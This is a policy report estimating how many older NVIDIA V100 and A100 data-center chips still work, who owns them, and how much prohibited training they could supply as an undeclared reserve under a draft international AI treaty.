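# Older data-center AI chips as a hidden compute reserve under an AI treaty

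## Older AI accelerators and the idea of a hidden reserve

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. Developers use accelerators to train models, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. NVIDIA, the American company that leads the market, introduced the V100 in 2017 and the A100 in 2020. Cloud companies, universities and government laboratories bought both in large numbers and have since moved on to faster chips. Many of the old chips probably still work, according to the notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimated accelerator sales, although opinions differ on how long such hardware lasts.

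These chips would matter in a new way if governments agreed to limit AI training, because a state could sign the treaty, open its modern data centers to inspectors, and leave a few warehouses of older accelerators off its declaration. A hidden reserve consists of working chips that a treaty party has not declared and could use for prohibited training, whether or not they are running or plugged in. It could include newer chips, but legacy accelerators are the hardest to account for because their sales left the sparsest records. Legacy accelerators are data-center chips of the A100's generation or earlier, introduced between 2017 and about 2021.

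### Measuring chips and training runs

Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Each entry in the result is a sum of products that does not depend on the other entries, so a chip with many small arithmetic units can work on thousands of entries at once. A conventional processor, or CPU, has fewer, more versatile units and computes far fewer entries at a time. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives this parallelism as the reason accelerators do so much better than CPUs on AI work. In the V100's datasheet, NVIDIA (2019) reports that one V100 trained an image classifier at 1,525 images a second, compared with 48 for a server with a single Intel processor. The V100 had the advantage of using shorter and faster number formats for part of the work, but the 32-fold gap is large enough that it would still be ahead without them.

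AI computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can do per second, written FLOP/s. The distinction matters for a treaty because a slow chip can do as many FLOP as a fast one if it runs for longer.

Chip makers advertise peak speeds, and no training run sustains them. The arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run actually uses; Dean assumes 40% in forecasting the compute of leading AI companies. The size of a run is then a simple product:

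FLOP in the run = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

### Why draft agreements limit both FLOP and chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Better algorithms and more computation make models more capable, and the treaty would limit both. It would restrict certain research to slow algorithmic progress. It would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. For comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

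A cap on FLOP is crude, as Scher and colleagues concede. Nobody knows at what scale of training a model becomes dangerous. Algorithms and data also improve, so a training run of fixed size produces a more capable model each year. If some research continued despite the restrictions, these improvements would make a fixed stock of hidden chips more useful over time, even as the chips aged.

Inspectors also cannot observe FLOPs directly, so they verify a FLOP limit by tracking AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and needed by the thousand for a large training run. If inspectors know how many accelerators a country has and how fast they are, they can multiply the combined peak speed by the time elapsed to get a ceiling on the training the country could have done. Every chip missing from the count makes that ceiling too low.

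Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from production onward, and monitor how all of them are used. Outside monitored facilities, no one could hold a concentration of chips with more combined computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

### Why chips already sold are harder to control

New chips are comparatively easy to track. Only a handful of companies handle an accelerator between its design and its delivery, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to its first owner. To find existing chips, Scher and colleagues would rely on supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence agencies, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

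The same gap exists for a chip sold last month, but much less was being recorded when the V100 and A100 were first sold. Epoch AI's estimates for NVIDIA begin in 2022, when the V100 had been on the market for about five years and the A100 for nearly two. The United States created a dedicated export classification for advanced computing chips in October 2022, so there are no licensing records under it for earlier shipments. A year later, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security defended its speed in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chip-making equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. Treaty negotiations would probably take longer than six months, and they would be visible to anyone who wanted to put chips aside.

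Older chips also lack security features that newer ones have. NVIDIA's product page describes the H100 as the first accelerator with built-in confidential computing, a hardware feature that seals off a whole workload from outside access, which implies that the earlier V100 and A100 lack it. This difference has limited bearing on verification, since confidential computing protects a customer's data and does not show an inspector how much training a chip has done. A treaty would benefit from tamper-resistant mechanisms that can distinguish training from inference, but Scher and colleagues treat these as still to be developed and expect inspectors to need physical access to chips at first.

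Still, a chip's age affects how it can be controlled later. Manufacturers could build monitoring or limiting mechanisms into future accelerators, and these would remain in the chips even if they were moved to a secret facility. Chips that have already been sold would have to be found before anyone could modify them.

### Four generations compared

To add up chips of different ages, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100, introduced in 2022, was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, where each number occupies 16 binary digits, is 989 trillion FLOP/s. The A100 reaches 312 trillion and the V100 125 trillion, which gives:

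- A100: 312 ÷ 989 = 0.32 H100-equivalents
- V100: 125 ÷ 989 = 0.13 H100-equivalents

About three A100s, or eight V100s, therefore match the rated 16-bit speed of one H100. Epoch AI instead compares chips by their 8-bit speed, because the major laboratories now train and run models largely in 8-bit formats. The A100 is still worth 0.32 of an H100 on that basis, though its 8-bit arithmetic handles only whole numbers. The V100's datasheet lists no 8-bit speed. If a V100 has to work at its 16-bit rate while an H100 uses 8 bits, the V100's value falls by half, to 0.06 of an H100.

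US export law uses a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of those operations. The A100's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and the V100's is 125 × 16 = 2,000. Halving the bit length usually doubles the speed, so TPP puts different number formats on a common scale. The A100's 8-bit speed of 624 trillion operations a second, for example, also gives 4,992. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set a threshold of 21,000 TPP, below which certain chips bound for China and Macau can qualify for case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. Dean counts only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000, a cut-off he placed just under the A100, so his totals exclude all V100s.

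The figures below come from NVIDIA's V100 datasheet, A100 datasheet (NVIDIA, 2021), H100 product page and Blackwell datasheet (NVIDIA, 2026). Blackwell is the generation after the H100's, and its column describes one of the 72 accelerators in a GB200 NVL72 rack. All columns describe the versions for multi-chip servers. TPP and H100-equivalents are calculated from the 16-bit speeds.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) |
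|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year introduced | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,500 |
| Peak speed at lowest precision (trillion operations/s) | 125 (16-bit) | 1,248 (4-bit integer) | 1,979 (8-bit) | 10,000 (4-bit) |
| Memory (GB) | 16 or 32 | 40 or 80 | 80 | 186 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 1,555 or 2,039 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| Link speed between chips (GB/s) | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,800 |
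| Maximum power (watts) | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,200 |
| TPP | 2,000 | 4,992 | 15,800 | 40,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 0.13 | 0.32 | 1 | 2.5 |

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its own memory, and link speed is how fast it can exchange data with other chips in the same server or rack. The 4-bit figure for the A100 is in NVIDIA's earlier datasheet but not in the 2021 edition.

The table lists lower speeds for the two newer chips than NVIDIA's pages do, because NVIDIA quotes those chips' speeds with "sparsity", a feature that speeds up the arithmetic when some of a model's numbers are zero. NVIDIA says the feature helps inference more readily than training. Speeds without it are half as high, according to the Blackwell datasheet and, for the H100, the *H100* page of Tübingen ML Cloud, a German university's computing service. Comparing Blackwell's advertised 5,000 trillion FLOP/s with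 the A100's 312 would suggest a gap of 16 times, when the like-for-like gap is 8.

Between the V100 and the GB200 chip, 16-bit speed rose twentyfold, memory bandwidth about ninefold and link speed sixfold. Because the old chips are less far behind in moving data than in arithmetic, their prospects are slightly better in work where data movement is the bottleneck. Power draw rose only fourfold, so the twenty V100s needed to match one GB200 chip on paper draw 6,000 watts, compared with 1,200 for the GB200 chip.

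NVIDIA's latest gains also come increasingly from short number formats. The chips in its newer GB300 rack have the same 16-bit speed as those in the GB200, but NVIDIA's specifications for the rack imply 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second per chip, 50% more than a GB200 chip. The GB300 chip's TPP therefore does depend on the format, at 40,000 based on 16-bit speed and 60,000 based on 4-bit speed. From here on, this report measures H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed, which is generous to old chips because it leaves out new chips' extra gains in shorter formats.

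Some of the V100s in a hidden reserve would perform below the figures in the table. NVIDIA also sold the chip as a plug-in card for ordinary servers, with a peak of 112 trillion FLOP/s and a connection of 32 GB/s instead of 300 GB/s.

### What one old chip adds to a training run

Comparisons between chips need a common case. The reference run lasts 100 days at 35% utilisation, a little below Dean's 40% to allow for older equipment. One hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, and 35% of that is the equivalent of 3.02 million seconds at full speed. So:

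- One A100 contributes 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 3.02 × 10⁶ s ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
- One V100 contributes 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 3.02 × 10⁶ s ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

In a 100-day run at 35% utilisation, an H100 would contribute about 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP and a GB200 chip about 7.6 × 10²¹. Roughly 1,060 A100s, or 2,650 V100s, would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. Each chip's contribution is proportional to time and utilisation, so a 200-day run would double it and a utilisation of 17.5% would halve it.

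How much a hidden reserve matters depends on three quantities: how many legacy accelerators still work, how much training they can do given their technical limits, and how many of them a state could keep undeclared. A large number for any one of these is not enough to establish a serious threat. Millions of surviving chips would pose no great threat if inspectors could find nearly all of them, or if the chips could not work together on one model.

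A reasonable argument for ignoring old chips is that they make up a small share of the world's computing stock. According to Epoch AI, sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of that stock even if no chip ever wore out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A hidden reserve of 100,000 A100s would be about 31,500 H100-equivalents, or 0.2% of that total.

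But a share of the world total is the wrong measure for a treaty that sets an absolute limit and puts most of the world's chips under monitoring. In the reference run, those same 100,000 A100s would perform 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 94 times the proposed limit for a single run. That figure assumes that all 100,000 would work on one job at 35% utilisation, which would be hard to achieve with hardware this old.

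## How many V100s and A100s were sold and how many still work

NVIDIA has not disclosed how many V100s or A100s it sold, though it has given round totals for the H100's generation and the one after it. Epoch AI has made two estimates, one from the chips in known data centers and one from NVIDIA's revenue. The estimates differ widely for the A100. For 2022, the chip's best year, the first implies 1.67 million chips and the second 0.73 million.

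The number still working is less certain again. It depends on how long accelerators last, and the best-known failure data come from other chips.

### Scaling up from known clusters

Epoch AI bases its estimate covering both chips on a database of AI clusters, which are groups of accelerators wired together to share work. It sorts the chips by generation, which NVIDIA calls Volta for the V100, Ampere for the A100 and Hopper for the H100. The calculation has five steps.

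1. Count the chips of each model that started work in known clusters each month. When an owner replaces a cluster's chips, remove the old ones from the count.
2. Multiply the chips by their price, starting from the launch price and lowering it by 30% a year.
3. Compare the result with NVIDIA's accelerator revenue three months earlier, since chips take time to install. Known clusters account for only about a fifth of that revenue, so the counts go up roughly fivefold. Epoch AI assumes that the missing clusters contain the same mix of chips as the known ones.
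4. Multiply the number of chips by their 16-bit speed to get FLOP/s.
5. Subtract the chips that have failed, assuming an average lifetime of five years.

If the clusters that opened in one quarter held $400 million worth of chips and NVIDIA's accelerator revenue for the matching quarter was $2 billion, Epoch AI would multiply every chip count by five. The revenue figure is partly an estimate too, because NVIDIA's data-center revenue includes networking equipment. Epoch AI assumes accelerators made up 80% of it throughout and thinks the true share stayed between 70% and 90%.

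The resulting series for Volta levels off at about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 2021 and 2022. The Ampere series peaks at 8.9 × 10²⁰ in the second quarter of 2024. Dividing by the speed of one chip gives:

- V100: 1.1 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.25 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 880,000 chips
- A100: 8.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.85 million chips

Both figures describe chips in service at the peak. NVIDIA must have sold somewhat more, since some had already failed or left their clusters.

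The second division also counts every Ampere chip as an A100. The A800, an export version for China, belongs in the count because it has the same arithmetic speed. But NVIDIA also sold slower Ampere cards, such as the A10, A30 and A40, which the published series doesn't list separately. If they supplied a tenth of the Ampere total, the number of A100s would fall to about 2.6 million. The V100 figure has a similar problem with the T4, a small inference card launched in 2018. T4s rarely appear in large clusters, so the scaling step probably counts some of the spending on them as spending on V100s, which inflates the V100 figure.

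Resale can make the estimate too high, and storage can make it too low. Epoch AI notes that a used chip can appear in a new cluster while the database still lists it in the old one. It argues that this has little effect on total computing power, because used chips would make up less than a twelfth of the total if chips change hands after three years and the total grows 2.3-fold a year. The effect on counts of old chips could be larger, because any double counting falls on the older generations. The count leaves out chips that owners have removed and put in warehouses, which are the chips a hidden reserve would consist of.

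Epoch AI tested its assumptions and found that its main results barely changed. For example, dropping the largest cluster in each quarter left total computing power at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. But Hopper chips made up 77% of that total at the end of 2024 and Volta chips 2%, so the V100 count could be wrong by half without visibly changing the total.

### Working from revenue and prices

The later estimate, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data, uses a simpler calculation that doesn't involve clusters. It divides NVIDIA's revenue from computing products among chip models, then divides each model's share by that model's price. The estimate starts in 2022, so it doesn't cover the V100.

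NVIDIA's data-center revenue was $15.0 billion in fiscal year 2023, which ran from about February 2022 to January 2023. Epoch AI attributes 75% of this, or $11.3 billion, to computing products and assumes an A100 price of $10,000 to $15,000. At those prices, all $11.3 billion would have bought 750,000 to 1.13 million A100s, but some of the money went to the first H100s and a little to software and cloud services.

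Epoch AI publishes the resulting estimates by quarter. They add up as follows:

| | A100 | A800 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from February) | 702,000 | 28,000 | 731,000 |
| 2023 | 193,000 | 93,000 | 286,000 |
| Both years | 896,000 | 121,000 | 1,017,000 |

The cluster series rises by 5.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s during 2022, equivalent to 1.67 million A100s. Uncertainty within the revenue model is too small to explain the difference, since its high-end (95th percentile) estimates for every quarter of 2022 add up to only 950,000.

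Most of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from price. Dividing $11.3 billion by the cluster method's 1.67 million chips gives about $6,800 per chip, well below the revenue model's range. The price is this low because the cluster method cuts the launch price by 30% a year, which leaves 49% after two years. Without that decline, the cluster method would give about 820,000 chips, close to the revenue model's 731,000.

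The reported prices favour the revenue model. Epoch AI cites CNBC for a price of around $10,000 for a standalone A100 in 2023, and the *Financial Times* for a similar price for an A800. At launch in 2020, an NVIDIA server with eight A100s listed at $199,000, or about $25,000 per chip including the rest of the server. Half that price per chip would be consistent with $10,000 to $15,000 in 2022, but not with $6,800.

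The cluster series contains about 3.0 million Hopper chips by the end of 2024. Allowing three months for installation, the comparable estimate from the revenue model is 3.03 million H100s, H200s and H800s sold up to September 2024. Since the two methods give similar totals for Hopper but not for Ampere, the error is more likely to be in the A100's assumed price than in the cluster method as a whole. The revenue model's estimates are also fairly close to NVIDIA's own figures. It estimates 4.3 million H100s and H200s through October 2025, compared with the 4 million outside China claimed by chief executive Jensen Huang, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, compared with the 3 million he claimed.

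Combining the two estimates gives a total of about 2.0 million A100s, compared with 2.85 million from the cluster series alone. The cluster series shows about 990,000 in place by the end of March 2022, which roughly matches sales to the end of 2021, and the revenue model adds 1.02 million. The combined total may still be slightly high, because the price problem would also have inflated the cluster counts for 2021.

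Overstating the price decline would have inflated the V100 counts more. About 44% of the V100s in the cluster series arrived in 2020, when the chip was three years old and the method valued it at 34% of its launch price. If the price had never fallen, the same revenue would correspond to only about 400,000 V100s over the chip's life. That is an extreme assumption, but 880,000 looks like the upper end of what NVIDIA sold.

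### How often accelerators fail

Epoch AI bases its five-year lifetime on two studies. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 NVIDIA GPUs in the American supercomputer Titan for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures per GPU. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) report that 16,384 H100s had 268 GPU-related failures over 54 days while Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model. That makes 16,384 × 54 ÷ 268 ≈ 3,300 days, or about nine years, between failures per GPU. Epoch AI took roughly the geometric mean of three and nine years.

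Neither study measured how long a chip lasts. A failure is any fault that takes a GPU out of action, and many are not permanent. An operator may be able to restart the GPU, replace a cable or a cooling part, or repair the board it sits on. Epoch AI therefore treats both figures as lower bounds on lifespan. (Failures that interrupt a run still matter for training, which is a separate problem from how many chips survive.)

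Neither figure is also a good guide to chips the age of an A100 installed in 2021. Titan's GPUs belonged to a generation well before the V100, and its problems may have been particular to that machine. The H100s in Meta's cluster were nearly new, so 54 days of data cannot show whether failures become more common in a chip's sixth or eighth year.

To turn these averages into a forecast, Epoch AI assumes that lifetimes follow a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. About two-thirds of chips then fail between the ages of 3.5 and 6.5. It also tried means of three and nine years. The share of chips still working at a given age is:

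share working = 1 − Φ((age − mean lifetime) ÷ 1.5)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a given point. An A100 installed in the third quarter of 2022 will be about 4.4 years old at the end of 2026. It has a 66% chance of still working if the mean lifetime is five years and a 99.9% chance if it is nine.

The second probability is hard to reconcile with the study behind it. A bell curve centred on nine years implies almost no failures in the first five, yet Meta's GPUs failed at a rate of about 11% a year from the start. If that rate stayed constant and every failure destroyed the chip, the share still working would be e^(−age ÷ 9), or 61% for the same A100. The nine-year bell curve better describes a case where operators can repair nearly all early failures and chips eventually wear out.

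### Whether the published series follows the lifetime model

Epoch AI does not appear to have applied its five-year model to each generation, because the older lines in its series do not fall steeply by 2024. Pascal, the generation before Volta, reaches 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2018 and stays there through the end of 2024, although the model implies that only about a tenth of it would remain by then. Volta drops from 1.1 × 10²⁰ to 8.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s during 2023 and then stops falling. The model implies about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ by the end of 2024, so the published figure is nearly 50% too high by Epoch AI's own assumptions.

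The lifetime model fits Ampere much better. Applied to Ampere's quarterly growth, it gives 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at the end of 2024, close to the published figure of 8.2 × 10²⁰. Epoch AI's description does not explain why the model matches Ampere but not the other two generations. Volta's drop in 2023 could be due to owners shutting down or upgrading clusters rather than chips breaking.

The discrepancy hardly affects Epoch AI's conclusion about total computing power, but it makes the 2024 figures a poor starting point for counting old chips. It is safer to treat each quarterly increase up to the peak as newly installed chips and use their age to calculate how many still work.

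### Survivors at the end of 2026

The table does this for the cluster series, in thousands of chips. The "constant rate" column assumes one fatal failure per nine years of chip operation, regardless of the chip's age. Totals may differ slightly because of rounding.

| Chip and year installed | Installed | Working, 5-year mean | Working, 9-year mean | Working, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
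| V100, 2017–2018 | 192 | 2 | 120 | 75 |
| V100, 2019 | 224 | 13 | 193 | 99 |
| V100, 2020 | 384 | 57 | 363 | 185 |
| V100, 2021 | 80 | 22 | 78 | 42 |
| **All V100s** | **880** | **95** | **754** | **401** |
| A100, 2020 | 109 | 24 | 106 | 55 |
| A100, 2021 | 596 | 231 | 590 | 326 |
| A100, 2022 | 1,667 | 1,072 | 1,664 | 1,018 |
| A100, 2023–2024 | 481 | 383 | 480 | 318 |
| **All A100s** | **2,853** | **1,710** | **2,840** | **1,717** |

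The cluster series implies 1.7 to 2.8 million working A100s and 0.1 to 0.75 million working V100s. The lifetime assumption matters far more for the V100, because most V100s will be more than six years old by then, while most A100s will be under five. The V100s will be past the five-year mean lifetime but well short of the nine-year one, so eight times as many survive under the nine-year assumption.

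If NVIDIA sold 2.0 million A100s, the lower total, the number still working falls to 1.2 million with a mean lifetime of five years and 2.0 million with a mean of nine years. The constant failure rate also gives 1.2 million. Uncertainty about how many A100s NVIDIA sold therefore matters almost as much as uncertainty about how long they last.

The calculation assumes that every chip has been running since it was installed. A chip that has spent years in storage has had less wear, although it may have other problems when someone switches it on. The calculation also does not subtract working chips that their owners destroyed, for example to protect data or because nobody wanted to buy them. Subtracting these would lower the V100 figure in particular.

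### What owners do with ageing chips

Companies that run accelerators know how long their chips last, but most of their public statements on the subject come from a debate about accounting. A company that buys a $12,000 chip spreads the cost over the chip's expected useful life, recording $4,000 a year if that is three years and $2,000 a year if it is six. Assuming a longer life therefore makes current profits look better.

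In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the largest cloud companies of understating depreciation by assuming overly long lives for their hardware. Jain's *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt* quotes his post on X, which estimated that they would understate it by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, he objected to assumed lives of five or six years when NVIDIA was releasing a new architecture about once a year.

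On NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 19 November, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that the A100s "we shipped six years ago, are still running at full utilization today", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. News reports repeated the six-year figure, but it cannot be right, because the A100 first shipped in June 2020, according to Epoch AI, less than five and a half years before the call. Her statement is good evidence that customers still wanted A100s, but it is weak evidence about what fraction had survived, because she gave no number of chips and no failure rate.

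In August 2026, Mike Intrator, chief executive of the accelerator rental company CoreWeave, disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware. The article's headline claim of profit nine years after deployment counts from the A100's launch. A chip installed in 2022, when A100 sales peaked, would be about seven years old when the contract ends. Even so, a customer has committed to paying for A100s at an age by which most would have failed under Epoch AI's default model.

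Prices support the same conclusion. In its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), CoreWeave said pricing for earlier generations of chips was "at or above where it was years ago". Its chief financial officer, Nitin Agrawal, added that it remained largely sold out of them, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog*. CoreWeave has an interest in saying so, since its finances depend on old chips continuing to earn money. Agrawal also said that only a very limited share of its capacity was coming up for renewal, so the company has not yet had to find new customers for most of its older chips.

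Some of this demand comes from the limits of older data halls more than from the chips' merits. Tom's Hardware points out that these halls cannot power or cool NVIDIA's newest racks without a rebuild. An owner who removed A100s from such a hall might have nothing better to put there.

Tom's Hardware cites an unnamed Google architect who in 2024 put the service life of data-center GPUs at one to three years. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports a claim by the research firm Alpine Macro that Google was running its own accelerators at full utilisation after seven or eight years. Neither claim deserves much weight, because the first is anonymous and the second comes from outside Google. The continuing market for A100s is evidence against the lower figure, since few customers would sign long contracts for chips that usually failed within three years.

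The dispute is mostly about how long a chip stays profitable, and an unprofitable chip can still work. If Burry is right, companies will retire large numbers of working accelerators early, and a state that wanted to stockpile them could buy them cheaply. If NVIDIA and CoreWeave are right, the chips will stay in commercial data centers longer, where they cost more to obtain and their use is documented in contracts and invoices. In either case, the number of working A100s would not fall much by the end of 2026.

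### A working range

The commercial evidence suggests that the five-year mean is too short for the A100, at least as a measure of when chips stop working, and that the nine-year cases are closer. A longer lifetime raises the estimate of working chips, while the price evidence supports the lower sales total, which reduces it. A reasonable range for the end of 2026 is 1.0 to 2.8 million working A100s, including A800s, with a central estimate of 1.7 million. The lower end is lowered from 1.2 million because the cluster method probably overcounted chips in 2021 as well.

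With only one method, the estimate of V100s still working can't be narrowed beyond 100,000 to 750,000. The central estimate of 300,000 starts from the 400,000 survivors implied by a constant failure rate, then subtracts some to allow for T4s and the falling-price assumption. CoreWeave's and NVIDIA's statements help little here because they concern a newer, faster chip.

The central figures for the two chips add up to about 0.57 million H100-equivalents, with a full range of 0.3 to 1.0 million. A100s account for more than 90% of the central total, so even a large error in the number of surviving V100s would have little effect on the estimate of the world's legacy computing power. It could matter more for a country or institution that bought mainly V100s.

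## Who owns the remaining V100s and A100s

NVIDIA's customers still have an estimated 1.7 million working A100s and 300,000 working V100s, but public sources place few of them in a named machine. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), a list of NVIDIA clusters by owner, tracked 41,208 A100s in mid-2026, about 2% of the 2.0 million that NVIDIA probably sold. The only evidence about who owns the rest is who bought NVIDIA's chips in general, which is reasonably good evidence for the largest buyers but poor for everybody else.

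### Chips in named machines

By October 2026 the list had grown slightly. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* names eleven A100 clusters with 43,784 chips between them:

- Meta's Research SuperCluster, 16,000
- Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, 13,824
- Perlmutter, at the US national computing center NERSC, 7,168
- Polaris, at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, 2,240
- a cluster at the Japanese company SoftBank, about 2,000
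- six public and university machines with between 16 and 752 chips each, 2,552 in all

All of these are public or university machines except Meta's and SoftBank's. Governments publish exact figures for their supercomputers, but companies rarely do. The index leaves out cloud services whose owners disclose no chip count.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched more widely for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, using company announcements, supercomputer rankings and reports of training runs. They found about 235,000 A100s and 203,000 V100s in systems that had started operating by March 2025. That is 12% of the 2.0 million A100s sold and a larger share of the V100s, 23% if NVIDIA sold 880,000 and about half if it sold 400,000.

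Public ownership probably explains much of that difference. Governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019, when the V100 dominated it, and about 15% in 2025. Pilz and colleagues think their dataset covers government machines much better than corporate ones, so the true public share was probably lower in both years.

The 12% coverage of the A100 is lower than the one-fifth share of NVIDIA's revenue that Epoch AI matched to known clusters, but the revenue figure averages several generations of chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate their coverage of the H100 and H200 at 20% to 37%.

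### Public supercomputers and their retirement

Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the world's leading AI supercomputer in 2019 and contained 27,648 V100s. The laboratory shut it down in November 2024. If every chip survived, they would make up 9% of the estimated 300,000 V100s still working. In the reference run they would perform about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a single training run.

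When a laboratory shuts down a supercomputer, it can scrap the chips, keep some as spares, transfer them to another public body or sell them as surplus. Lists of operating machines cannot show which of these happened. The State of AI Report's chip counts begin with the A100, so they would exclude Summit's V100s even if another institution were using them.

The operators of the large public A100 machines will face the same choice. NERSC, which runs Perlmutter, is installing an early-access system for its next supercomputer, Doudna. Argonne, which runs Polaris, plans two machines with a total of 110,000 Blackwell chips, almost 50 times as many chips as Polaris has. Leonardo's operator has started adding H100s. Perlmutter, Polaris and Leonardo together contain 23,232 A100s, and if these machines follow the usual pattern, most of those chips will leave service within a few years.

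### The large US technology companies

Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google are probably the largest owners of A100s, but none has published a total. Epoch AI estimates their holdings of NVIDIA chips from their share of NVIDIA's data-center revenue. Averaging the analysts' estimates through 2024 gives 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta and 8% each for Amazon and Google, or 48% together. Applied to 1.7 million working A100s, those shares give:

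- Microsoft: 0.21 × 1.7 million ≈ 360,000
- Meta: 0.11 × 1.7 million ≈ 190,000
- Amazon and Google: 0.08 × 1.7 million ≈ 140,000 each

The total is about 800,000 A100s, or 250,000 H100-equivalents. Meta's 16,000 located chips would be less than a tenth of its estimated holding.

The main weakness of this estimate is that it applies recent ownership shares to A100s sold from 2020 onward. Most of the analysts' evidence describes 2024, and Epoch AI extends it back to 2023 with more uncertainty. In the earlier years, AI was a smaller part of the four companies' business. If their share was 35% in those years, they would own about 600,000 A100s, and other holders would have 200,000 more than estimated.

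The shares are also based on purchases, so the estimate would still count an A100 bought in 2021 as the buyer's even if the buyer has since sold it. Continuing demand for A100 rentals suggests that most are still in service with cloud companies, but nobody has published figures on how many no longer are.

### Smaller clouds and AI developers

Oracle was a significant buyer at the end of the A100's run. In October 2022 NVIDIA announced that Oracle would add "tens of thousands" of A100s and H100s, without saying how many of each.

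CoreWeave, now the largest of the specialised AI clouds, owned few GPUs in the A100's peak years. It ended 2022 with 17,000 GPUs and 10 megawatts of capacity, or 588 watts per GPU. Epoch AI infers from this low figure that the fleet was a mix of A100s and smaller cards. It also assumes that CoreWeave retired half of that fleet in 2023 and that all the GPUs it added that year were H100s. On those assumptions, CoreWeave has far fewer than 17,000 A100s, under 1% of those still working. Its remarks about strong demand for old chips, quoted in the previous section, are therefore weak evidence about A100s owned by others.

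There are dozens of other specialised clouds, and Epoch AI thinks they may own most of the NVIDIA computing power that it cannot assign to a named company. This unassigned share is about a quarter of the total across all chip generations. The clouds' share of A100s could be quite different, because recent chips dominate totals measured in computing power.

Most AI developers rent their chips, so the A100s they trained on generally belong to a cloud company and are already in the estimates above. Pilz and colleagues, for example, list the cluster that trained GPT-4 as Microsoft's. Meta and xAI own their chips, but nearly all of xAI's are in two data centers filled with newer Hopper and Blackwell chips.

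### Universities and ordinary companies

The university machines on the State of AI Report's list are small. Berzelius, at Linköping University in Sweden, has 752 A100s, and Delta, at the University of Illinois, has 440. Many departments must own a server or two that no list would include.

The number of research papers that mention a chip is an indirect measure of how widely it is used. Air Street Press projects that 15,327 papers will mention the A100 in 2026, about the same as in 2025, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and H200. Mentions of the V100 are falling by 34% a year. Researchers also cite chips they rent from a cloud provider, so these counts measure use rather than ownership. They are consistent with the survival estimates, in which most A100s still work but many V100s do not.

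Ordinary companies are the hardest owners to identify. Some now publicise their newest hardware. The drug company Roche reports 2,176 Blackwell chips on its own premises, and the trading firm Jane Street has 4,032. The list has no A100s at companies of this kind. Banks, drug makers and manufacturers were plausible customers in 2021 too, but they have little reason to announce a five-year-old purchase.

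### China

China's stock needs a separate estimate because US rules changed what NVIDIA could sell there. The relevant dates are:

- **Until August 2022:** NVIDIA could sell A100s to most Chinese customers, as it had sold V100s since 2017. On 26 August the US government told the company to stop exporting the A100 and H100 to China and Hong Kong, according to Gamers Nexus. The general export rules followed in October.
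- **October 2022 to October 2023:** NVIDIA sold the A800, an A100 with slower links to other chips, and the similarly modified H800. New US rules then stopped both.
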